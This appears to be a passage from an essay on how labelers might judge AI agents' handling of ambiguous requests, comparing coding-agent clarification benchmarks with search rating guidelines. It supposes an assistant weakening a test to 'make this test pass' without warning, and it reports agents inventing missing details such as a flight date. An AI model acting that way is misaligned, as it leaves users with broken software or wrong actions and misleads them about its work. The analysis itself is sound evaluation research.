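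Coding agents seem to understand the general goal of a request better than its details. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) measured how much of the necessary information three agents covered before they wrote code. Each agent ran on six language models, and the table shows the average coverage of their plans.

| Agent | Where to make the change | How to make it | Constraints and checks |
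|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 79.7% | 64.5% | 41.6% |
| Codex | 65.6% | 49.0% | 37.1% |
| OpenCode | 43.8% | 31.1% | 24.8% |

When working out the requirements, all three agents covered intent and scope most reliably. They did worse on details such as how to structure the code, where Claude Code covered 54% of the expected points and Codex 42%. A labeler who checked only whether each agent had understood the request would miss most of these gaps. But an agent may get a detail right in the code without mentioning it first, so low coverage doesn't prove that the finished software is bad.

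*SWE-Clar* (2026) measures clarification and the finished software separately. A coding agent questions a simulated client who has the full requirements, while a supervising model checks that each reply is accurate and reveals no more than the agent asked for. The agent then takes a test on the requirements, which produces a clarification score, and builds the software, which has to pass acceptance tests. This method suits long requests better than listing possible meanings does, because it checks each requirement separately. But someone must write the full requirements first, and a real client often hasn't decided what they are.

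*ClarEval* (2026) removes information from clear coding tasks, for example by deleting the logic but keeping the description of the input. Both tests instruct agents to ask about missing information, so they measure how well agents ask when told to, not whether they would ask unprompted.

*CONTRA* (2026) reports that coding agents often miss necessary questions when left to decide for themselves. An older method, ClarifyGPT, produces many unnecessary questions because it writes several programs for the same request and asks about the differences in how they behave. *CONTRA* keeps only the questions whose answers would change what the program does. With a limit of five questions, it best balanced missed and unnecessary questions in tests with four agents, including ones built on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Labelers could use the same criterion for a wedding toast, favoring a question about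 whether the couple would enjoy a joke about the groom's first marriage over one about the number of guests, which probably doesn't matter.

### Acting on the wrong reading

In 2012, Google listed an astronomy magazine called *Mercury* as a minor meaning of [mercury]. Suppose someone subscribes to the magazine, insures their car with Mercury Insurance, and tells an agent to "cancel Mercury," meaning the magazine. If the agent cancels the insurance, the user could drive uninsured for weeks before noticing. A search engine that made the same mistake would only show a page about canceling insurance, and the user would close it.

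Search users may also want to do something, such as pay a parking ticket, but the search engine only takes them to a page where they can do it. They still see the amount and the ticket number before they pay, whereas an agent that pays for them can remove that last check.

The Needs Met scale can't show how much worse the agent's mistake is. Its lowest rating, Fails to Meet, covers both useless and harmful results. Preference labels have a similar weakness, because a labeler would prefer the right cancellation to the wrong one whether the damage is trivial or serious. Labelers would need to record how bad a mistake would be and whether the user could undo it. As calculated earlier, asking can be worthwhile even when the agent is 95% sure, if a mistake would be bad enough.

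There is some evidence that agents guess when they shouldn't. *AgentAbstain* describes a test called Noisy-ToolBench, in which agents tended to invent missing details for their software tools instead of asking for them. For example, an agent that books a flight without knowing the date has to make one up. *AgentAbstain* itself tests agents in a working software environment and pairs cases where the agent shouldn't act yet with similar ones where it should. An agent that always stops to ask would therefore do badly on the cases where it should act.

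Agents can often find out what the user meant without asking. In the Mercury example, the agent could search the user's email, and if it found only a magazine subscription, it wouldn't need to ask. A labeler therefore has to judge both what the agent did and what it checked first. Search raters never have to do this, because a search result has no earlier steps to examine.

### When the likeliest meaning doesn't serve the user

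Sorting the meanings of a request by likelihood doesn't help a labeler when the request is clear but an answer can fulfill it without serving its purpose. Suppose a programmer tells an assistant to "make this test pass." The quickest way to comply is to weaken the test, which would leave the programmer with broken software and no warning.

Google's manual partly deals with this. Its accuracy rules stop a page from scoring well just because it matches what people hoped to hear, and its harm rules can override a popular meaning. Google also warns that a short answer could be misleading on complex topics or on subjects such as health and money, so a comprehensive one may be critically important. Most people who ask whether two medicines are safe together probably want a yes or no, but a labeler following this guidance would prefer an answer that also explained the dose at which the combination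 becomes dangerous.

However, these rules cover only a page's content, and an answer can be accurate and harmless without being good for the person who gets it. A full solution to a homework problem breaks none of these rules, but a student with an exam the next day might learn more from a hint. Another student might only want to check a finished answer. Next-turn labels wouldn't settle which response is better for the student either, because they reward an assistant for giving users the answer they expected.

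Labelers could try to judge what is good for each user, but they would often be wrong, and some would impose their own values. Google guards against this by forbidding raters to rate by personal opinion and by refusing to accept a plain recipe for [is egg salad healthy]. That caution works badly in the programmer's case, where the mistake is to follow the words too closely.

*HumanAgencyBench* treats clarifying questions as a way to support people's control over their own decisions. An assistant could ask the student, "Do you want the full solution or a hint?" This leaves the choice to the student, though a tired student may well pick the full solution and learn nothing from it.
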